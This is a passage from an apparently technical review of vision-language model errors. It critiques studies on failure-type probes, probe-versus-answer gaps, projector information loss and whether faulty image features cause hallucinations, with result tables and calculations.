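| Decision | Image-token state | Last prompt token | Last eight prompt tokens | Chance |
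|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognised | 86.7 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| Evidence lost to damage | 97.0 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| Answer correct | 36.0 | 54.1 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Fact accessible once named | 33.2 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is the most impressive result and the hardest to interpret. It comes from separating clean pictures of entities the model doesn't recognise from pictures degraded with Gaussian blur, added noise, JPEG compression and down-sampling. Even the mildest level combines a blur of 2.5 pixels with noise of standard deviation 25, and shrinks the image to three-quarters of its size before enlarging it again. A probe could therefore separate the classes by detecting damage, without learning anything about whether the model can still recognise the entity, and a simple image-quality check might do as well.

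Vo and colleagues describe this as a controlled stress test and say it doesn't solve naturally occurring visual failures. A better test would use the pictures the model still recognised at the highest damage level. If the probe measures lost recognisability, it should give them low scores, but a damage detector would give them high ones. Researchers could also compare two versions of the same photograph, from just before and just after the model stopped recognising the entity.

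When Vo and colleagues trained the probe on PopVQA and applied it unchanged to iNaturalist, its score fell to 84.9. Blur affects pictures of moths and palaces similarly, so a probe that detected only damage might have transferred better. This probe may have learned to recognise damage partly through features specific to PopVQA's pictures.

The damaged pictures probably also affect the recognition score of 86.7, because they count as unrecognised examples at the tree's first decision, along with the unknown entities. The chance levels support this reading. Llama's chance level of 66.3 implies that 33.7% of its examples are unrecognised, while unknown entities make up at most 26.4% of any model's undamaged examples on either dataset.

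This could explain most of the result. Suppose 745 of 1,000 examples show recognised entities and 255 don't. Vo and colleagues say they balanced the two kinds of recognition failure, so about 128 of the 255 should be damaged. A probe that put the damaged pictures last and ranked the other 872 at random would have a precision of 745/872 at every level of recall, or a PR-AUC of about 85.4, which is only 1.3 points below the reported average.

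The comparison is approximate because the numbers don't quite fit the stated class balance. With equal classes, the chance level for the second decision should be 50, not 31.4. The same calculation gives 81 if damaged pictures actually make up about a third of the unrecognised examples, and 90 if they make up about two-thirds.

The probe's results also differ widely between models. In Qwen2.5-VL, the recognition probe reaches 91.3, more than damage alone would explain under any of these assumptions. In Qwen3-VL, it scores 81.4, slightly below the chance level of 82.1. Retraining the probe without the damaged pictures would show how well it works on entities in clean photographs, which is what matters for an early warning.

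However, image-token states reach only 36.0 when predicting a correct answer, compared with a chance level of 29.6. This is partly because they contain no information about the question, and PopVQA has at least two questions for every entity. The last eight prompt tokens reach 62.7, though HALP has already shown that a probe can do well from the question alone.

The factual-access results are hard to interpret. Vo and colleagues see a "weak but useful" signal in the best score of 53.5, which is 3.7 points above the reported chance level. But the image-token probe scores only 33.2, far below chance. When half the examples are positive, even a completely reversed ranking scores about 31, so 33.2 would mean that image-token states separate the two classes almost perfectly, but in the wrong order.

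An incorrect chance level is a more likely explanation. Based on the outcome shares above, unrecallable facts should make up between 17% and 36% of the two kinds of factual failure. If they are the positive class, 33.2 is close to chance and 53.5 is well above it. The class counts in the test set would confirm this or rule it out.

### Sending each failure to a different remedy

Predicting the type of failure is useful if it leads to a remedy that works. Vo and colleagues multiplied the probes' probabilities along the branches of the tree and chose the most likely outcome. If that outcome was success, they kept the model's answer. Otherwise, they sent the case to GPT-5 for one of four kinds of help and ran the original model again.

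For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 repaired the image. For an unknown entity, it named and briefly described what the image showed. For the two factual failures, the original model first named the entity. GPT-5 then rewrote the question to include that name if the predicted failure was an unrecallable fact, or supplied one to three relevant facts if it was an unknown fact.

| Model | PopVQA before | PopVQA after | iNaturalist before | iNaturalist after |
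|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 31.0% | 63.9% | 10.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.5% | 62.3% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.1% | 64.3% | 6.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 55.1% | 12.1% | 45.5% |

The gains range from 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points, but they don't measure how well the probes choose a remedy. In most of the eight settings, the largest share of the gain came from the unknown-fact branch, where GPT-5 supplied the missing facts. GPT-5 was asked for evidence "for answering the question", so the added text could contain the answer itself. For the moth, a useful fact would be that the species is native to Europe and Asia. The unknown-entity branch also draws on GPT-5's knowledge. The description of Mukden Palace, for example, could easily mention that it is in China.

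The results compare accuracy only before and after the help. To measure the value of routing, one could supply GPT-5's facts for every question, whatever the probes predict, and see how much accuracy routing adds. If supplying the facts every time worked almost as well, the main benefit of the probes would be fewer calls to GPT-5. Choosing among the four remedies at random would be another useful baseline.

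Wrong routing can also do harm. Suppose the probes sent the palace photograph to the unknown-fact branch. The original model would misidentify the building as the Forbidden City. GPT-5 doesn't receive the image in this branch, so it would return accurate facts about the Forbidden City, making the original model even more likely to answer Beijing.

Rewriting the question and repairing the image both contributed to the total gain. Rewriting adds no outside facts and repair supplies only a picture, so these gains are better evidence that the original model could do more with what it already had.

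### Recognising an entity without recalling the fact

The unrecallable-fact branch rests on a finding from several other studies that models often answer a question about a named entity correctly but fail when a picture replaces the name. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tested this in seven models. Asked when Stonehenge became legally protected, one model gave the correct year, 1882. Given a photograph and a question about "the landmark in the image", it said 1970.

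The researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the entity in the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer with an uninformative image, such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, the models answered correctly 84.70% of the time with the name alone and 42.05% of the time with the picture alone.

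This selection probably widens the gap. It keeps only questions that the model has just answered correctly when given the name, which favours the name in the later comparison, and some of those answers may have been lucky. Cohen and colleagues also required the model to identify the entity, but not to know the fact, and found smaller drops, from 45.3% to 27.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 47.6% to 43.3% for Qwen2-VL. The halving therefore applies to known facts in Ashok and colleagues' sample, and isn't the usual drop when a picture replaces a name.

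Ashok and colleagues then trained linear probes on layer 20 of a LLaVA model to detect these failures. The probes were 92.55% accurate on landmarks, compared with 52.80% for always guessing the more common outcome. They were even more accurate on food, everyday objects and arithmetic with handwritten digits. On OKVQA, whose pictures and questions are less controlled, their accuracy fell to 64.32%, compared with 51.34% for the same guessing strategy.

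The highest figures may partly reflect repeated questions. Outside the digit task, the researchers paired each question with five pictures of the same entity. If the five pictures were divided between the training and test data, the probe could have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. It is also unclear whether the probe's warning comes before the model answers. One passage describes the state at the last input token, but the description of the probe's training refers to the final output token, which exists only after the model has answered.

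A test on new data is more convincing because the probe can't have memorised the questions. A probe trained on the other image sets let LLaVA answer 66.58% of the OKVQA questions with an error rate of 39.23%. This was modestly better than a threshold based on the probability of the model's answer, which let it answer 57.97% with an error rate of 42.08%.

### Does recognition come too late?

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the decoder uses so many layers to identify what the picture shows that too few remain to recall the fact. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had proposed a similar explanation for two-step text questions, such as "Who was the mother of the transistor's inventor?" The model may identify the inventor only in layers that no longer hold the fact about his mother. In that study, copying a later hidden state back into an earlier layer often led the model to the right answer.

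To find when the identity of a pictured entity reaches the decoder's text positions, Cohen and colleagues ran the model on a picture of one entity and replaced its image-token states with those from a picture of another. When they did this in the first half of the decoder, the model usually named the second entity. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer changed to the original entity when they replaced the states at around layer 20 of 32. By then, the text positions had received the identifying information from the original image.

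However, the projected encoder features already contained enough information to name many entities, even without further processing at the image positions. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the image-token states unchanged from the decoder's input until layer 20. A LLaVA variant with a SigLIP encoder could still name almost half of the entities it normally recognised, and one with a CLIP encoder could name over 30%.

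*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) proposes a more specific mechanism. When a language model reads an entity's name, feed-forward blocks in its early layers retrieve facts about that entity. In LLaVA-style models, the image tokens don't yet resemble the name in those layers. The model recognises the entity in later layers, after the blocks that could have retrieved the facts.

Eleven of the 14 vision-language models recalled fewer facts from pictures than from text, even after the researchers discarded pictures that the model couldn't identify. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19%, compared with 30% for its original language model. For three LLaVA-style models, the researchers then gave the original language model the name of what was pictured and copied the output of its early feed-forward blocks into the vision-language model. This corrected the answers to an average of 35% of the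 questions that only the language model had got right. Copying the same output to random positions corrected 16%, so part of the benefit didn't depend on where the output was copied.

Another result complicates the timing explanation. Cohen and colleagues separated entities that the model could identify using early image-token states from those that needed more layers. If timing were the main problem, the gap between text and pictures should have been smaller for the first group. In the CLIP version, it was slightly larger, at 18.2 points compared with 15.4 for the second group. They suggest that the identity may be available early at the image positions but reach the question's tokens too late.

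Asking the model to reason in words before answering also helped beyond the cases that late recognition would predict. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 28% to 43%, although their probes had found that it recognised entities early. The original language model it was built from gained only five points from the same prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which recognised entities late, fell from 19% to 18%.

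In Venhoff and colleagues' test, Gemma-3-12B recalled facts equally well from pictures and text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recalled them almost as well from pictures as from text. Yet in Vo and colleagues' data, unrecallable facts made up at least 13% of every model's examples on each dataset, including those of these two models. The difference may come from the recognition tests, since Venhoff and colleagues required the model to name the entity and Vo and colleagues only required it to confirm the name. Some facts that Vo and colleagues' tree labels unrecallable may therefore belong to entities that the model never properly identified.

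Others may result from the second attempt alone, because rewording a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Rewording the question without naming the entity would show how often this happens.

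## When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives the wrong one

A model can get the factual questions about palaces and moths wrong because it lacks knowledge about what it recognises, but a question about the picture itself doesn't require that knowledge. If a model calls a red traffic light green, either its image features lack the colour, or they contain it and the answer doesn't reflect it. Several groups have tried to tell these cases apart by training a probe to answer the question from the features, and the probe often does far better than the model. This is good evidence that the encoder captured more than the model's answers reflect. But the gap is easy to overstate, because the probe gets training, and sometimes information, that the model doesn't.

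### The same question at four points

HALP's probes predicted whether the model would be wrong. The probes in this section learn the task itself, such as counting the circles in a drawing. Researchers freeze the model and train one probe on the encoder features, another on the projector's output and sometimes a third on the decoder's states. They compare each probe's accuracy on new images with the accuracy of the model's written answers. A large drop in accuracy from one stage to the next suggests where the information was lost or became harder to use.

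Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) reported an early result of this kind in *Vision language models are blind*. Their benchmark, BlindTest, uses simple drawings, such as two circles that may overlap or two lines that cross up to twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models averaged 86.7% on the circles, where guessing gives 50%, and 56.8% on the crossings, where guessing gives 33%. Linear probes on features from two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, reached at least 99.47% accuracy on both tasks, using features from either before or after the projector. Because the probes used different models, their accuracy can't be compared directly with that of the four commercial models.

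In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to photographs and to the decoder. They averaged the vectors at each point and trained linear probes to name common objects, identify dog breeds and bird species, and count up to four objects. The models answered the same questions by choosing from a list. The table shows accuracy for two models with 7 billion parameters.

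| Task | Model | Encoder | Projector | Decoder | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Common objects | LLaVA-NeXT | 98.6% | 98.2% | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| Breeds and species | LLaVA-1.5 | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Breeds and species | LLaVA-NeXT | 90.2% | 86.1% | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| Counting | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
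| Counting | LLaVA-NeXT | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes after the projector. The accuracy of the written answers also depends on the size of the language model. On dog breeds, LLaVA-NeXT's written answers were 31.0% accurate with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 49.4% accurate with a 34-billion-parameter one, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at 90% to 91%.

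Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training in connecting these features with names. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples (0.17%) concerned dog breeds. An encoder can place two breeds in clearly separate regions of its feature space even when nothing in the language model links either region to a name. The probe learns that link because it is trained on labelled pictures from the same dataset used to test it.

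In counting, the decoder probe is exactly as accurate as the written answer in both models, as one would expect if the averaged output vectors mostly contained the answer the model was about to give. The probe's fall to 81% therefore doesn't show that the count was missing from the decoder's earlier layers.

### Slant that a probe can measure

Zhang and colleagues, who found that models gave only a few standard angles for tilted surfaces, also probed the features for the geometry. Each picture shows two flat, dotted surfaces that meet in a ridge or a valley, and only the spacing and shape of the dots indicate the angle. When asked whether the shape was convex or concave, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right half the time, which is chance. A linear probe on the averaged output of its patch merger, which serves as the projector, was right 96% of the time.

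The probe also predicted optical slant with an $R^2$ of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. Optical slant corresponds directly to the texture gradient, and the probe could read it almost perfectly after the encoder's first layer. But the models had to state the physical slant, which also depends on the field of view and on whether the surfaces form a ridge or a valley. The probe's $R^2$ for physical slant at the same point was 0.828, which is still high and is the fairer figure to compare with the models' answers.

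The layer-by-layer results show why a lower probe score doesn't prove that information was lost. For physical slant, $R^2$ rose from 0.329 after the first layer to 0.879 around layer 18, fell to 0.769 after the last layer, and rose again to 0.828 after the patch merger. The merger receives only the last layer's output, so it must have put information that was already there into a form that a linear probe on averaged features could use.

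The drop was much larger in Chameleon, a model that processes image and text tokens in one transformer from the start. $R^2$ for physical slant fell to 0.065 at the final layer, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the last step of generation discards the geometry. However, no later layer uses the final layer's states at the image positions. The model computes its answer from image states at earlier layers, so this drop can't explain the models' errors.

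Fine-tuning offers a fairer comparison between probe and model. Zhang and colleagues trained the linear probe for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,000 labelled images, and its average error was 14.5°. When they fine-tuned some of the model's attention weights on the same kind of data, the model's average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°, and its accuracy on ridges and valleys rose from 50% to 96.8%. Its answers still clustered at certain angles, though more finely than before. Much of the original gap therefore came from the model's lack of training on the task. The result also supports the view that the encoder had captured the slant.

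### What averaging hides

Most of these probes receive one average vector per image, while the language model receives every patch. The averaging can make the features look worse than they are.

One experiment from 2026 used objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. The researchers trained probes on the averaged features of 14 encoders, compared them with probes trained on shuffled labels, and kept all views of an object on the same side of each split. The probes recovered information about totals, such as the number of blocks, distinct colours and visible floors. But no encoder's features gave the complete list of the number of blocks of each colour for more than 3.5% of the objects.

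Those probes had only 100 objects to learn from. The researchers then used 800 other objects to train a probe that could give some patches more weight than others. It recovered the exact list for 61.7% of the objects from Qwen3.5-27B's encoder, 65.0% from Qwen's projector, and 44.7% from Gemma 4 31B's encoder. Qwen itself answered correctly for 3.0% of the objects, and Gemma for 4.0%. The probe's failures on the remaining third of the objects with Qwen may reflect a limit of Qwen's features. But the scores were still rising as the training set grew, so the failures may equally reflect a limit of the probe.

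Here too, training the language model closed the gap. With the encoder and projector frozen, fine-tuning on the 800 objects raised Qwen's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%.

Averaging over patches may also explain the odd result in *Response Wide Shut?*, because an object's position is hard to recover from an average. On questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, the written answers were correct more often than the probes at the encoder and projector. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that models need better visual encoders for spatial tasks. But LLaVA's language model gets all its information about the picture from the features being probed. If it answers correctly more often than the probes, beyond what guessing could explain, the features contained information about position that the probes missed.

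### Loss at the projector

Even when the encoder features contain the answer, the projector could lose it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how much this stage changes the features. They found each image's $k$ nearest neighbours in a collection, first using the encoder features and then using the projected ones, and calculated the share of neighbours that stayed the same:

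$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}.$$

LLaVA kept at most 61.6% of the 100 neighbours. Idefics2, which compresses each image into 64 tokens, kept about half, and Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth.

Qwen2.5-VL's projector does the most damage by this measure, but a retrieval test suggests the opposite. The researchers searched a set of bird photographs for matches and measured how often the first five results included one.

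| Model | Encoder features | Projected features |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's neighbours changed most, but its retrieval performance more than doubled. A projector can reorder neighbours without losing information. For example, multiplying one coordinate by ten can change which points are closest, but dividing it by ten restores the original. Li and colleagues note that they use "information loss" broadly, to include such changes in geometry.

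Their other method comes closer to measuring real loss. They trained a network $f$ to recover each patch's encoder vector $u_i$ from all the projected vectors $v$, and recorded the error for each patch:

$$L_i = \lVert u_i - f(v)_i \rVert^2.$$

A better network might recover more, so the reconstruction error gives an upper limit on what is unrecoverable. In one example, LLaVA answered "18" when asked for the fifth number in a picture, and several of the patches that showed the answer were among the hardest to reconstruct. Li and colleagues report that areas with high error reliably predict where models struggle. The error could provide an early warning because it can be computed from the image alone, but the question is still needed to tell whether the damaged patches matter.

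The projector is unlikely to be the main problem, at least for LLaVA. It turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096, so it doesn't have to discard information. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 lost about four points at the projector on breeds and species and none on counting. Idefics2's projector is more likely to lose detail, because it reduces about 664,000 numbers per image to 262,000.

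### A good score on one task

High probe accuracy on one task is weak evidence of performance on another. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) built vision-language models that differed only in their frozen encoder. Most of the encoders had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so their ImageNet accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can name the main object from their features.

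This accuracy poorly predicted how well the finished models performed. In the MaxViT family of encoders, it rose from 83.4% in the smallest version to 84.9% in the largest, while the average score for locating objects fell from 15.8 to 10.8 and the average for answering questions fell from 58.8 to 57.3. The researchers also trained linear probes on other classification datasets, and some encoders that did well there still produced poor vision-language models. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suggest that large classifiers keep what identifies the main object but drop much of the information about where things are.

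Another of their results supports the opposite worry, that a model can fail to use good features. With an encoder trained for object detection, one model scored 13.1 on locating objects. The researchers replaced its two-layer projector with a three-layer one and retrained the model the same way, and the score rose to 44.6. The encoder was frozen throughout, so its features contained the position information both times. Someone judging the encoder by the first model's answers would have wrongly blamed it for the low score.

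### Controls

A probe may also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the property of interest, and different controls catch different problems.

Chandhok and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels to test whether the probes were simply flexible enough to fit anything. If a probe does well with the true labels and badly with the shuffled ones, the features have some connection with the task. This control can't detect a shortcut, though. Suppose every photograph of one dog breed was taken on snow. A probe could identify the breed from the snow, and it would still pass the control because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the snow as well as with the dog's appearance.

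Near-duplicate images need to stay on one side of the split, as do the repeated images in HALP. BlindTest, for example, draws each arrangement of two circles at three image sizes, and resizing could give the encoder three almost identical inputs. The experiment with coloured blocks avoided this problem because it split the data by object.

Removing the relevant part of the image is the most direct check for shortcuts. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) asked models to match a marked point in one image with one of four marked candidates in another. A probe given the markers' locations chose correctly 80.4% of the time with InternVL3.5. When Zhang turned everything except the markers grey, the probe still scored 78.0%, so its accuracy depended little on the rest of the image. Zhang therefore used images without markers for his main comparison of what image tokens contain.

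### When the gap is only a bias in the output

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 for two objects that are in a picture, and 0.7 and 0.6 for two that are not. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers "yes" four times and is right half the time. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would make all four answers correct, using only the probabilities the model already produces. A probe that also gets all four right is therefore not enough to show that the model has knowledge missing from its output probabilities.

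Zhang's objection to probing studies is that a gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's is not evidence of a deeper failure if recalibrating the output can close it. He therefore fitted a small correction to the probabilities of the four answer letters and compared probes with the corrected answers. He also distinguished probes that read the position where the model produces its answer, and so use only information available to the model at that point, from probes that are given the locations of the reference and the candidates, which the model has to find for itself.

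In one task, the second image contains an exact copy of a marked squiggle from the first. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the copy 41% of the time, while the probe at the answer position reached 64% and the probe given the locations reached 100%. The perfect score means little, because the copies have identical pixels and even the encoder's output is enough to match them. The 64% is the useful comparison, and a gap of 21.3 percentage points between that probe and the model remained after calibration. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B on shapes with familiar names, calibration removed the gap.

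The pattern was different for photographs, where the task was to match corresponding points on different objects of the same kind. In all three models that Zhang compared, the probe at the answer position did no better than the calibrated output. A probe on the image tokens around the points scored 14 to 26 points higher than the answer-position probe. The information was in the image tokens but had not reached the answer position.

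Even a signal at that place may not affect the answer. Zhang removed the directions that the probe used to find the matching squiggle, and in another test made them two or four times stronger. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than it did with edits to random directions. The model's answer therefore didn't depend on what this probe was reading, though the model could still use the same information held elsewhere.

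Training can teach a model to use information that a probe finds in its features. Zhang adjusted only part of 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, about 0.02% of its parameters, and accuracy on the photographs rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. The encoder did not change, so the improvement must have come from better use of existing features.

### How many errors have the evidence

These experiments compare accuracies, so they don't measure what share of a model's errors occur despite good features. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated this share in *Encoded but Unused* for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Their probe reads image-token states, which don't depend on the question in the two models they tested. It uses only the patches inside the object's annotated bounding box, and applies the model's output layer to each patch to rank every word in the vocabulary.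 If the traffic light is red, a patch gets a high score when "red" ranks above most other colours. A classifier then combines the scores from all layers, and a similar classifier checks for the object itself.

The probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

No probe is perfect, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived limits on the true share, $\mu$. Let $q$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence. These include the errors where evidence really is missing and the probe notices, so

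$$q \ge (1-\mu)\,t,$$

where $t$ is how often the probe correctly reports missing evidence. Nobody can observe $t$ directly. The researchers replace it with $q_-$, the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing after they have made the evidence less visible, for example by blurring the object. If $t$ is at least as large as $q_-$, then

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{q_-}.$$

The resulting lower limits are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's $q$ is 0.156, so its limit corresponds to a $q_-$ of about 0.69, which means the probe still found evidence in roughly three out of ten cases after the damage.

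That could be because blurring left the colour visible, which would make the limit cautious, as intended. Or the probe may be relying on something other than the colour in the image. It reads the image tokens after the language model has processed them, so a patch the model recognises as banana might produce the answer "yellow" from language alone, even in a dark photograph. The limit fails if such associations cause more probe errors when evidence is truly missing than when the researchers have blurred it. Black-and-white versions of the photographs would help to separate colour in the image from colour the model associates with the object.

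The probe also has advantages over the model, because it is told where the object is and which answer to look for. The 84.4% is therefore best read as the share of errors in which the right evidence could be found with that information. Increasing the model's attention to the object's region corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. So the probe does identify errors that are easier to fix, whatever the exact share.

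*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports similar figures for POPE. The correct answer was the top choice at middle layers in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. But as in VaLiD's yes-or-no tests, some layers would favour the correct answer by chance. On MMVP, a harder benchmark, LLaVA's figure was 29.5%.

### Low uncertainty, wrong answer

If the visual features contain the answer, an accurate visual uncertainty score should be low even when the model answers incorrectly. This limits how well such a score can predict errors.

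Suppose a score flagged exactly those images whose features lacked the evidence, and never flagged a correct answer. By Veikherman and colleagues' estimates, it would catch 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's. The formula for a two-value score used earlier for HALP gives AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.65. With the lower limits, which leave more errors for the score to catch, the AUROCs rise to 0.61 and 0.70.

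The ceiling would be higher for questions about small print or badly lit scenes, where evidence is missing more often than in questions about the colour of an annotated object. A graded score could also do better than a flag if models tend to overlook faint evidence. Even so, a patch score or an embedding's spread could measure visual uncertainty perfectly and still miss most errors of this kind.

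A probe trained on the model's mistakes could predict errors that arise in the language model. For example, it could learn that a model nearly always misjudges the angle of dotted, slanted surfaces, and recognise such pictures from features that encode the slant very well. A system that treated this correct warning as a sign of a poor photograph would request a sharper one and probably get the same wrong angle again.

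## Do faulty image features cause the wrong answer?

A probe can show that a model's features contained the right answer, but not why the model gave a wrong one. To find the cause, researchers have to change the features and see whether the answer changes. Two studies did this and reached opposite conclusions. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the objects models invent start with faulty image features. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the features are usually good enough and that a language prior overrides them. Both sets of experiments show that answers depend on image features, but neither measures how many errors on ordinary photographs come from faulty features.

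### Pictures that lead to errors

Xu and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs from COCO and asked ten questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" about each one. They counted an image as hallucinated if the model got any of the ten wrong. They then measured the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the embedding of its reference caption, for 500 hallucinated images and 500 images without errors. The average was −0.122 for the hallucinated images and 0.158 for the images without errors.

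The averages don't show how well this similarity separates the two groups. If it were normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, its AUROC would be 0.76 for a standard deviation of 0.28 and 0.64 for one of 0.56. A warning system couldn't use the similarity in any case, because computing it requires a correct caption.

The label is also very broad. The model's average accuracy on POPE is 84.2%, so if errors were independent, about 82% of images would have at least one error in ten questions. Crowded scenes may be overrepresented in the hallucinated group because small or half-hidden objects are harder to recognise. A short caption also leaves out more of a crowded scene, which could lower the similarity even if the encoder represented every object correctly.

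It is also unclear whether the low similarity arises in the encoder. Xu and colleagues later use the same kind of similarity to train the model, and there they take the image and text representations from the last layer. If they also used the last layer here, the difference could have arisen inside the language model.

Their second measurement uses Smooth Grad-CAM, which estimates from gradients how much each part of an image contributed to the output and averages the resulting heatmaps over several noisy copies. If $p_i$ is the share of the heatmap's total weight at location $i$ out of $n$, its normalised entropy is

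$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when all the weight is in one place and 1 when it is spread evenly. For objects that were in the picture, it was 5.1% higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. For absent objects, it was 6.2% lower. Xu and colleagues conclude that when the model answers wrongly, it misses the region it needs if the object is present and focuses on an irrelevant region if the object is absent.

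A simpler explanation is that heatmaps are more concentrated whenever the answer is "yes". The wrong answer is "no" when the object is present and "yes" when it is absent, so this would produce both differences. The heatmap is calculated from the model's output, so its concentration may reflect the answer without causing it. Comparing heatmaps for correct and wrong "yes" answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

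### Making the features worse, and better

Xu and colleagues also changed the image or the encoder and measured the effect on POPE.

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Gaussian noise added to the image | 0.739 |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 0.751 |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 0.822 |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 0.864 |

The first two changes show that bad features can cause errors, but not that they cause the errors the model makes on clean images. The unmodified model answered 15.8% of the questions wrongly, and noise added 10.3 percentage points. The noise explains the increase, but the original errors could have a different cause.

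The stronger encoder provides more relevant evidence because it reduced the error rate on clean photographs from 15.8% to 13.6%, a net reduction of about one-seventh.

However, Xu and colleagues don't say what they retrained when they replaced the encoder. LLaVA-1.5's projector takes 1,024 numbers per patch, while CLIP ViT-B/16 produces 768 and SigLIP-SO400M produces 1,152, so they must have trained at least a new projector. They may have fine-tuned the language model too. That training could explain some of the two-point differences. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla kept the same frozen encoder and more than tripled a model's score for locating objects by changing the projector and retraining. Retraining the original CLIP version several times would show how much accuracy varies when the encoder stays the same.

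The POPE results are also evidence that co-occurrence influences the model's answers. POPE's random and adversarial subsets use the same photographs but ask about different absent objects. The adversarial subset asks about objects that often appear in other photographs with something shown in this one. The reported accuracy and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 14% of the absent objects in the random subset and 35% in the adversarial one. The encoder features are identical for both subsets, so a difference in the features can't explain the increase.

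The encoder may still be partly responsible. CLIP learned from captions, so its features for a desk without a keyboard may already resemble those for a desk with one.

### Training against altered images

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with adversarial noise that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The attack takes 100 steps and can change each pixel by up to 16/255, or about 6% of its range. In 500 successful attacks, the projected image vectors changed by an average of 5.7%, and the text states deep in the language model changed by 2.6%. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that the problem is mainly in the visual features, and that even clean images are close to the point where the model starts to hallucinate.

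Neither conclusion follows from these numbers. The noise is added to the image, so it can change the answer only by changing the image vectors, whatever makes that answer fragile. The answers also changed after only a small shift in the text states, which could equally mean that the language model is too sensitive.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on pairs of original and attacked images, moving the text's embedding closer to the original image's and away from the attacked image's. This raised POPE accuracy from 0.842 to 0.881, compared with 0.851 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data. When they replaced the attacked images with false captions written by GPT-5.5, accuracy reached only 0.849. They conclude that the improvement comes from correcting visual faults.

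But the training changed the language model, the projector and the encoder together, and the language model's learning rate was twenty times the encoder's. The improvement was also largest on the adversarial questions, where co-occurrence does the most harm. False "yes" answers fell from 35% to 22% on those questions and from 14% to 11% on the random ones.

Repeating the training with the encoder and projector frozen would test this directly. If accuracy still reached about 0.88, the original features would have been good enough, as they were when researchers fine-tuned only the language model to count coloured blocks.

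### Different encoders, different mistakes

The effect of changing the encoder is clearer in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training. The team first trained the projectors, then fine-tuned all the parameters, including the encoder's.

Their benchmark, VHBench-10, pairs accurate captions of 2,000 photographs with false versions written by GPT-4o-mini, for a total of about 10,000 examples. Each false caption is supposed to contain one of ten kinds of error. The model makes a mistake if it assigns the false caption a higher probability than the accurate one. The table shows the percentage error rates for six encoders on five of the ten kinds.

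| Encoder | Object category | Colour | Counting | Text | Absolute position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| DINOv2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 8.1 |
| EVA-02 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| SAM | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| Vary | 5.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 14.1 |

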